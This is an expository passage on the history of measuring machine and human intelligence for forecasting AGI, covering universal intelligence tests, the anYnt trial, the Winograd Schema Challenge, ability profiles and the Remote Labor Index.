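Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expected, but did not prove, that the score would settle in a long test and depend less and less on the reference machine.

### One task, different interfaces

The test was also supposed to be universal, with every subject getting the same task and only the interface changing. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, add that a fair interface should neither give away part of the solution nor hide part of the task. This still leaves a lot of choice in how to present the task. For example, a program can read the state of a game as a string of characters, but people would do much better with a picture.

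How intelligent a subject appears can depend heavily on the interface and speed of the test. People assumed that Kate Allatt, who had locked-in syndrome, was in a vegetative state until they realised that she could spell out words by blinking. A chimpanzee called Ayumu can note the positions of the numerals 1 to 9 after seeing them for 60 milliseconds, a time in which many people struggle to locate even one. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo propose trying many speeds and levels of detail and taking the subject's best result as its score. A low score may then mean only that the tester has not yet found the right interface.

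### Twenty people and a learning program

The Spanish research project anYnt tried to turn the design into a working test between September 2009 and December 2011. Its ultimate goal, according to its *Anytime Universal Intelligence* page, was to measure the intelligence of higher animals, humans and machines in a universal and practical way. *Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) reported the first trial on both people and a program.

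The subject moves between cells, which people saw as coloured squares on a screen. Two objects, Good and Evil, move at the same time, each repeating the same fixed sequence of moves. Landing on Good's cell brings a positive reward, and landing on Evil's brings a negative one. The subject doesn't know this at first and has to work out which symbol is Good and where it will go next. Each test had seven environments, with three to nine cells. The smallest environment lasted 20 steps and the largest 80, and a person needed roughly 20 minutes to complete the test.

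The 20 people were doctoral students, researchers and teaching staff from a university department. The program was Q-learning, which Legg and Veness had tested under the name Q(0). It keeps a table of estimates, one for each action in each situation. The researchers had tuned its two settings by trying 400 combinations in 1,000 sessions each. Every person faced the same environments as one run of the program.

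Q-learning averaged 0.259 (standard deviation 0.122) and the people averaged 0.237 (standard deviation 0.150). An analysis of variance found no significant difference between the two groups (P = 0.506) or between environments of different sizes (P = 0.877). With only 20 people, these results are compatible with a true average about 0.05 higher for people or about 0.09 higher for Q-learning.

Even a lead of 0.05 would be a poor result for people. In *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, a master's thesis on the same prototype, Insa Cabrera (2011) also tested some very simple programs. One was given the identity of the Good object from the start and moved to its cell whenever it was within reach. In an environment with eight cells, this program averaged close to 0.5.

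Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had expected that tests like theirs would be needed to determine when people had built a machine as intelligent as themselves, which some researchers then thought was about twenty years away. Taken at face value, the trial's results meant that Q-learning was already such a machine in 2011. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded that the test was at fault. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo later wrote that the prototype might still be universal, since people and programs could both take it, but that it did not measure intelligence properly.

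### Why people did no better

The trial kept little more of the 2010 design than the balanced rewards and the principle of one task with two interfaces. In *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge that the prototype was not an anytime test, because it did not adapt to the subject. Everyone got environments of the same sizes in the same order. Good and Evil did not react to anything, whereas in the full design any computer program could control them. The researchers let subjects see the whole space, and estimated complexity by compressing Good and Evil's sequence of moves with an ordinary file-compression program and measuring the result.

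The researchers gave the lack of adaptation as one explanation for the result, but adaptation alone would have changed little. People had an average reward of 0.24 and the program 0.26, so step 4 would have raised the level by about 12 per cent per environment for people and 13 per cent for the program. Both would have advanced at nearly the same rate until they reached environments hard enough to separate their scores.

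The researchers suspected that the patterns were too simple to separate people from Q-learning, and there is some evidence for this. Rewards fell as complexity rose, and the correlation was stronger for Q-learning (−0.444) than for people (−0.257). The thesis also found a steeper decline for the program, so if both trends continued, people would eventually pull ahead. But participants already found the harder patterns very difficult to memorise. Longer sessions might well help the program more than people, because Q-learning learns slowly. In the eight-cell environment it climbed to about 0.625 over 10,000 steps, while the longest session in the trial had 80 steps.

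Insa Cabrera describes a questionnaire that participants filled in after the test, and their answers suggest a simpler reason. Most said they didn't understand how the exercises worked until halfway through, and had mostly acted at random before that. By then the patterns were getting longer. Some also found the colours of the squares distracting while they were trying to work out why they were getting rewards. Q-learning received a plain list of what was in each cell, without colours.

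This also weakens another of the researchers' explanations, that people could not apply what they learned in one exercise to the next. They could not reuse a particular pattern, but once they understood Good and Evil, that knowledge helped in every later environment. A practice round might have raised their scores considerably. The trial seems to have mostly measured how quickly people can guess the rules of an unfamiliar game, which is a small part of intelligence.

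### Adding other agents

The researchers also blamed the absence of other agents. Human intelligence evolved among rivals and partners, and a randomly generated environment has almost no chance of containing anything intelligent. Adding agents by hand makes the test circular, because the environment's difficulty then depends on how intelligent those agents are, which is what the test is supposed to measure. The group proposed starting with randomly generated agents, testing them together, replacing those that do badly, and repeating this over many generations, so that each generation faces more capable agents than the last. They called the result the Darwin-Wallace distribution.

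In *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012) ran a more modest test on existing programs. They put six agents into environments with nine cells. The agents were Q-learning, two similar learning algorithms, a random agent, the program that follows Good, and an "oracle" that could foresee Good's next move. Agents that landed on the same cell shared the reward.

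When each agent was tested alone, the three learning programs got close to the follower's score of just over 0.5 after 10,000 steps, but they did no better than the random agent when all six agents were together. The learning programs still failed to reach 0.02 in 10,000 steps after the researchers removed the oracle and the follower, so strong competition was not the main cause. With the random agent removed too, Q-learning and one of the other learning programs got close to 0.2, but only after 100,000 steps. Making the agents cooperate by giving each one the average of everyone's rewards did not help either, because it made it harder for each program to learn which of its own actions had been good.

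The main reason is the size of the table, because these programs treat every arrangement of objects as a separate situation. With nine cells, Good, Evil and one agent can be arranged in 648 ways, but with six agents there are up to about 38 million arrangements. The thesis had already found the same weakness in a setting where agents shared the space but did not have to share rewards. Q-learning's score dropped there even though the other agents did not affect the rewards it could get.

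So the experiments showed more about coping with irrelevant information than about social intelligence. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues guessed that people would still manage in these environments, and that comparing them with programs would then show the real difference between the two, but they did not test any people. If they were right, a few extra objects on the screen would have been enough to put people ahead of Q-learning. But a programmer could then write a learner that ignores irrelevant objects.

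## One score or many: forecasting AGI and recognising it

Around the time of the anYnt project, other researchers were looking for ways to recognise AGI without a universal formula. Some wanted one benchmark that every research group would use. Others mapped human abilities or organised contests.

### A formula or a common benchmark

A single formal score such as Υ is attractive because it would settle arguments. It applies to any machine, and its scale extends beyond human level. But nobody can calculate it, and Rohrer wrote in *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark* that an incomputable benchmark "would be of no practical value".

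Brandon Rohrer, a researcher at Sandia National Laboratories, wanted a practical task instead. He wanted it to reflect the field's real goals, require many kinds of problem solving, and produce a numerical score rather than a pass or fail. It also had to be cheap to run, easy to explain, and usable for both weak and strong systems, and it had to judge them by performance, regardless of method. AGI researchers used such different methods that they had no other fair way to compare results, and they often had to guess what each other's systems might eventually do.

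The main argument against a common benchmark is that people will optimise whatever it measures. Rohrer imagines a company that judges itself by its number of injuries and could get a perfect score by doing no work. He also notes that rats sometimes outperform people at weighing risk against reward, so on a benchmark that measures reward, a machine's move from human level to rodent level could count as progress. The 2011 trial, in which Q-learning kept up with university staff, was a similar result. Rohrer went no further than the list of criteria, and thought several useful benchmarks would be better than waiting for one that everybody accepted.

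### A map of childhood

In October 2009, researchers met at the University of Tennessee to try to draw up a roadmap to AGI. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) published the result in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*. They thought that even an agreed mathematical definition of intelligence would leave out the "human-level" part, because people are good at the kinds of environment in which human intelligence develops, and nobody knows how to describe those environments formally.

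Adams and colleagues took their end goal from Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI, who wrote in 2005 that human-level AI would mean automating most of the tasks people do for pay. He wanted general systems that could learn any of thousands of jobs, rather than a special program for each. The starting point was a newborn child. Between these two points, the researchers placed test scenarios on a map with two axes, one for a child's individual abilities and one for its engagement with other people. In one scenario, a program has to learn video games its developers have never seen, using only the picture, the sound and the controller. In others, it attends a preschool, works through the school reading curriculum, or joins a high-school class.

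The best known is the coffee test, which comes from a remark by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. A robot arrives at a stranger's home, explains why it has come, finds the kitchen and the coffee, makes a cup the way the householder likes it and serves it in another room. It may ask questions but gets no physical help. Most ten-year-olds could do this after a little practice. A programmer could not prepare the robot for every kitchen, even by giving it a database of every coffee machine ever sold.

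These scenarios test skills that people recognise, and researchers can work on them in any order. The obvious way to cheat is to write what Adams and colleagues call a "big switch statement", a program that identifies the task and hands it to one of many specialised programs. They hoped to discourage this by using broad families of tasks in places the developers had not seen, such as an arbitrary preschool.

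They also listed 14 areas of competence, from perception to emotion, and suggested that a system that did well on tasks covering half of them would have made very substantial progress, while one that reached 90 per cent would be "almost there". They admitted that this was not a rigorous measure. It could badly mislead a forecaster, because the last 10 per cent might take longer than all the rest.

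### Many contests, and what happened to one of them

Marcus, Rossi and Veloso organised a workshop in Austin, Texas, in January 2015 with the aim of replacing the Turing test with a series of contests. In *Beyond the Turing Test* (2016), they argued that intelligence has many dimensions and that no single test could measure it. The proposals included school science exams, questions about films and videos, and building something from a bag of parts. Science's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2015) reported that the organisers hoped to hold trial competitions by early 2016, then revise and repeat them regularly. According to Nautilus, Marcus imagined an eventual "Turing Decathlon", and the group avoided predicting when a machine would win it.

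A set of contests is harder to beat with one trick than a single contest, and organisers can replace an event that turns out to be too easy. But at the workshop the computer scientist Dan Weld warned that researchers would game any narrow test without making real progress, as soon happened with the Winograd Schema Challenge, one of the proposed events.

Hector Levesque had proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge as an alternative to the Turing test. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large" and the same sentence ending in "too small". The program has to identify what "it" refers to. Changing one word changes the answer, so a rule based on grammar alone is right for one sentence and wrong for the other. People use common sense about sizes and containers, usually without noticing that the sentence is ambiguous.

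*The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz) reports on the first contest, held in July 2016. The opening round had 60 questions about pronouns, mostly from published books and articles. To win the $25,000 prize, a program had to score at least 90 per cent in both rounds and come within five points of human performance. *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, 2016) describes an earlier trial of a larger pool of questions on 21 people, who gave the intended answer 91 per cent of the time.

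Six programs entered. After the organisers had corrected for a punctuation problem in the input files, the scores were:

| Entrant | Score |
|---|---|
| Quan Liu, second and third systems | 58% |
| Quan Liu, first system | 48% |
| Nicos Issak | 48% |
| Patrick Dhondt | 45% |
| Denis Robert | 32% |

Random guessing would have scored 44 per cent, according to an organiser interviewed in IEEE Spectrum's *Winograd Schema Challenge Results*. The best programs got 35 questions right, compared with the 26 expected from guessing. None qualified for the second round, which would have used real Winograd schemas.

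Little more than three years later, a language model scored 90.1 per cent on the standard collection of schemas. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), two of whom were organisers of the contest, concluded in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that solving the schemas was no substitute for common sense, let alone intelligence. The designers had assumed that a program able to reason with the knowledge in the schemas would also know a great deal more. This assumption is reasonable for a person but fails for machines, for the same reason that IQ tests do. The computer scientist Ed Hovy had predicted in 2011 that a smart graduate student would solve the problem, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system that did much better than chance.

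A forecaster who relied on this test in 2016 would have seen the low scores and expected programs to take longer to reach the goal than they did. When programs reached it in 2019, the same forecaster would have overestimated how close they were to AGI, which was still a long way off.

### The Measure of All Minds

Hernández-Orallo (2017) brought the formal and practical approaches together in *The Measure of All Minds*, a book on testing people, animals and machines. In the preface, he proposes treating living things as particular cases among all possible minds, and rethinking existing psychological tests rather than throwing them away.

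Hernández-Orallo had already drawn the central distinction in a 2014 lecture, *AI Evaluation*. Task-oriented evaluation measures how well a system does a particular job, which is what the buyer of a chess program wants to know. But designers put so much of their knowledge into specialised systems that the results partly measure the designers. He says it was really Deep Blue's research team, helped by a powerful computer, that defeated Garry Kasparov. Ability-oriented evaluation assesses what a system could do or learn to do, including on problems it has never faced, and he thinks general systems need this kind. *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on evaluating awareness in AI, adopts the distinction because isolated successes are a poor guide to how a system will behave when conditions change.

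The lecture also gives a formula for the average performance Φ of a system π on a set of tasks M:

Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) E[R(π,μ)], summed over every μ in M

Here p(μ) is the weight of task μ, and E[R(π,μ)] is the system's expected result on it. Legg and Hutter's Υ has this form, with every computable environment in M and weights that favour those with short programs. A score for the 2009 roadmap would also have this form, with human skills in M and weights chosen by the testers. A benchmark uses different tasks and weights from Υ, but somebody still has to choose both.

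An average also hides how a system gets its score. Suppose a test has ten levels of difficulty. One program solves everything up to level 5 and nothing above it, while another solves half the items at every level. Both average 50 per cent, but only the second can do anything at level 10. In the book's chapter *From Tasks to Tests*, Hernández-Orallo (2017) therefore recommends plotting performance against difficulty. Reporting a separate result for each ability gives an ability profile of the system.

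Such a plot needs a measure of difficulty that does not depend on who takes the test. The C-test had one for letter series, and Hernández-Orallo extended the idea to tasks in general. A later note, *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018), defines the difficulty of a task as the logarithm of the number of computing steps needed to find an acceptable way of doing it, including the steps spent trying out and checking candidate methods. The tester has to say what counts as acceptable, because a task has no definite difficulty without a required standard.

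### Why linear gains can cost exponential resources

With logarithms to base 2, each extra level of difficulty doubles the number of steps needed to solve a task by search. A task of difficulty 20 takes about a million steps, one of difficulty 30 about a billion, and one of difficulty 40 about a trillion. The book makes a similar point about one part of intelligence, where linear gains on an objective measure need exponentially growing resources.

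The result bears on whether an AI could improve itself very rapidly to far beyond human level. Bayesian Investor's review *The Measure of All Minds* (2017) took it as some evidence that this could happen only if a large surplus of computing hardware already existed for better software to exploit. The reviewer also came to think such a surplus more likely, but called the overall claim too narrow to settle the matter.

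That seems right. Part of the result comes from measuring difficulty on a logarithmic scale, which doesn't measure how much a machine could achieve with one more level. As the reviewer says, linear gains in IQ imply nothing simple about gains in the ability to take over the world. The number of steps a search needs can also fall. Hernández-Orallo points out that an agent may find a general method, such as learning from examples, in fewer steps than it would need to find the ideal solution to a particular task. A machine that improved its own methods might therefore gain several levels without more hardware.

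Even if every level requires a doubling of computing power, the outcome depends on how fast the doublings come. If they come once a year, the machine gains one level a year and there is no explosion. If the machine can speed up the doublings in proportion to its level, its level grows exponentially. The book's argument rules out unlimited gains from fixed resources and fixed methods, but it does not show how quickly the resources or methods will improve.

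### What forecasters asked about

A forecast has to name an event so that people can later agree on whether it has happened. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) collected several candidates. Besides the coffee test, it lists Ben Goertzel's proposal that a robot should enrol at a university, take classes as people do and get a degree. It describes Nilsson's test, in which machines do the jobs people do, as more demanding still.

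Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed AI experts in 2012 and 2013 about an event close to Nilsson's, the arrival of "high-level machine intelligence". They defined this as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median estimate was a 50 per cent chance that such a machine would exist by some time between 2040 and 2050.

Shane Legg, who had defined Υ with Hutter, did not use it in his own forecasts. At the end of 2011 he wrote on his blog that he expected human-level AGI in about 2028, with 2025 as the most likely single year. He also predicted that an impressive "proto-AGI" would appear within eight years. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, essentially all learnt rather than programmed, and would solve simple problems, including new ones.

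To make the same forecast with Υ, Legg would have had to choose a reference machine, settle for an estimate such as AIQ, and work out a person's score, which he and Hutter had been unable to do. If someone had forecast that a machine's Υ would reach 0.3 by 2028, nobody would have known what the machine could do or whether to worry about it, whereas everyone has a rough idea of what it would mean for machines to do most jobs.

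Job-based definitions have their own faults. People can disagree about which professions count under Müller and Bostrom's definition and how to show that a machine can do them. The definition also gives no warning that machines are getting close, since the answer stays "no" until they can do most professions. Legg's proto-AGI partly fixes this by adding an earlier milestone, with a list of abilities that anyone can check.

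### Profiles from 2025 and 2026

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, count a machine as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They divide these abilities into ten areas, following the theory of human intelligence behind most modern IQ tests. Each area is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
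|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

This is close to the 2009 roadmap's list of competences, with tests adapted from those psychologists use on people. But the order of progress is very different from a child's. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics, including calculus, and none for storing new memories, which small children can already do.

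OpenAI released the two models 29 months apart, and a straight line through their total scores reaches 100 in early 2029. But both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, so a straight line through those scores never reaches 10. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the score for each ability along with the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI (2025)* also criticises averaging the ten abilities. Multiplying the scores instead would give both models zero.

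One number can still be enough for comparing existing models, if their abilities rise and fall together. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for a general factor in language models' scores, like the *g* that psychologists find in people. On five common benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variation among 19 models, against 40 to 60 per cent in typical studies of people. Some of this reflects progress over time, because later models were better than early ones at everything. On a set of four benchmarks, the factor's share peaked at 92 per cent for models from 2023 and early 2024, then fell to 64 per cent after models trained to reason at length appeared in late 2024.

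Hernández-Orallo had conjectured in his book that the general factor would become stronger as machines became more intelligent. Krakauer's figures suggest the opposite, but the last one is based on only four models. A general factor is also calculated from differences between models, so it cannot show that they all lack an ability. If every model scores zero for long-term memory, that row of the profile has no effect on the factor, however much long-term memory matters for recognising AGI.

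Hernández-Orallo's recent work reports a profile of abilities without combining them into a total score. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote and *Nature* later published, rates each test question on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of a field, and how unusual the question is. Levels run from 0 to 5 and above. A model's ability on each scale depends on its results on questions at different levels, not on how other models perform. In the paper's simplified example, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low.

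The researchers rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks and tested 15 language models. Larger models had more knowledge, while models that work through a problem step by step were better at reasoning and, more surprisingly, at understanding other minds. The ratings also predicted whether a model would get a particular question right, even on unfamiliar benchmarks, where their predictions were better than those of other methods.

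The approach, which the team's *ADELE technical blog* connects with Hernández-Orallo's 2017 book, is the clearest case of ability-oriented evaluation so far. Its difficulty levels come from written descriptions with examples, which a language model applies to each question, and not from counting computing steps, as they once did. Zhou and colleagues consider "working memory" and "processing speed" unhelpful ideas for machines, although the corresponding rows account for a fifth of the points in the table above. Their method predicts what an existing model will do with a new question, which helps anyone deciding whether to rely on that model. Forecasting AGI would also require predicting the profiles of models that do not exist yet and deciding which profile is enough to count as AGI.

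### A score based on paid work

The Remote Labor Index is closer to Nilsson's test. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the result is judged at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In the same month, Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5 at 57 out of 100 on their own test, and the gap between the two results shows why they warn against using their score to predict automation. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported a Remote Labor Index score of 41.3 per cent for its model Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

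Unlike Müller and Bostrom's definition, the index produces a new score whenever somebody tests a new model, so a forecaster can predict when models will reach a given score. It does not explain why scores rise, because an agent that fails a project for lack of memory gets the same score as one that fails for lack of vision or judgement. It also covers only work that a freelancer can deliver over the internet, so a machine with a perfect score could still fail the coffee test.
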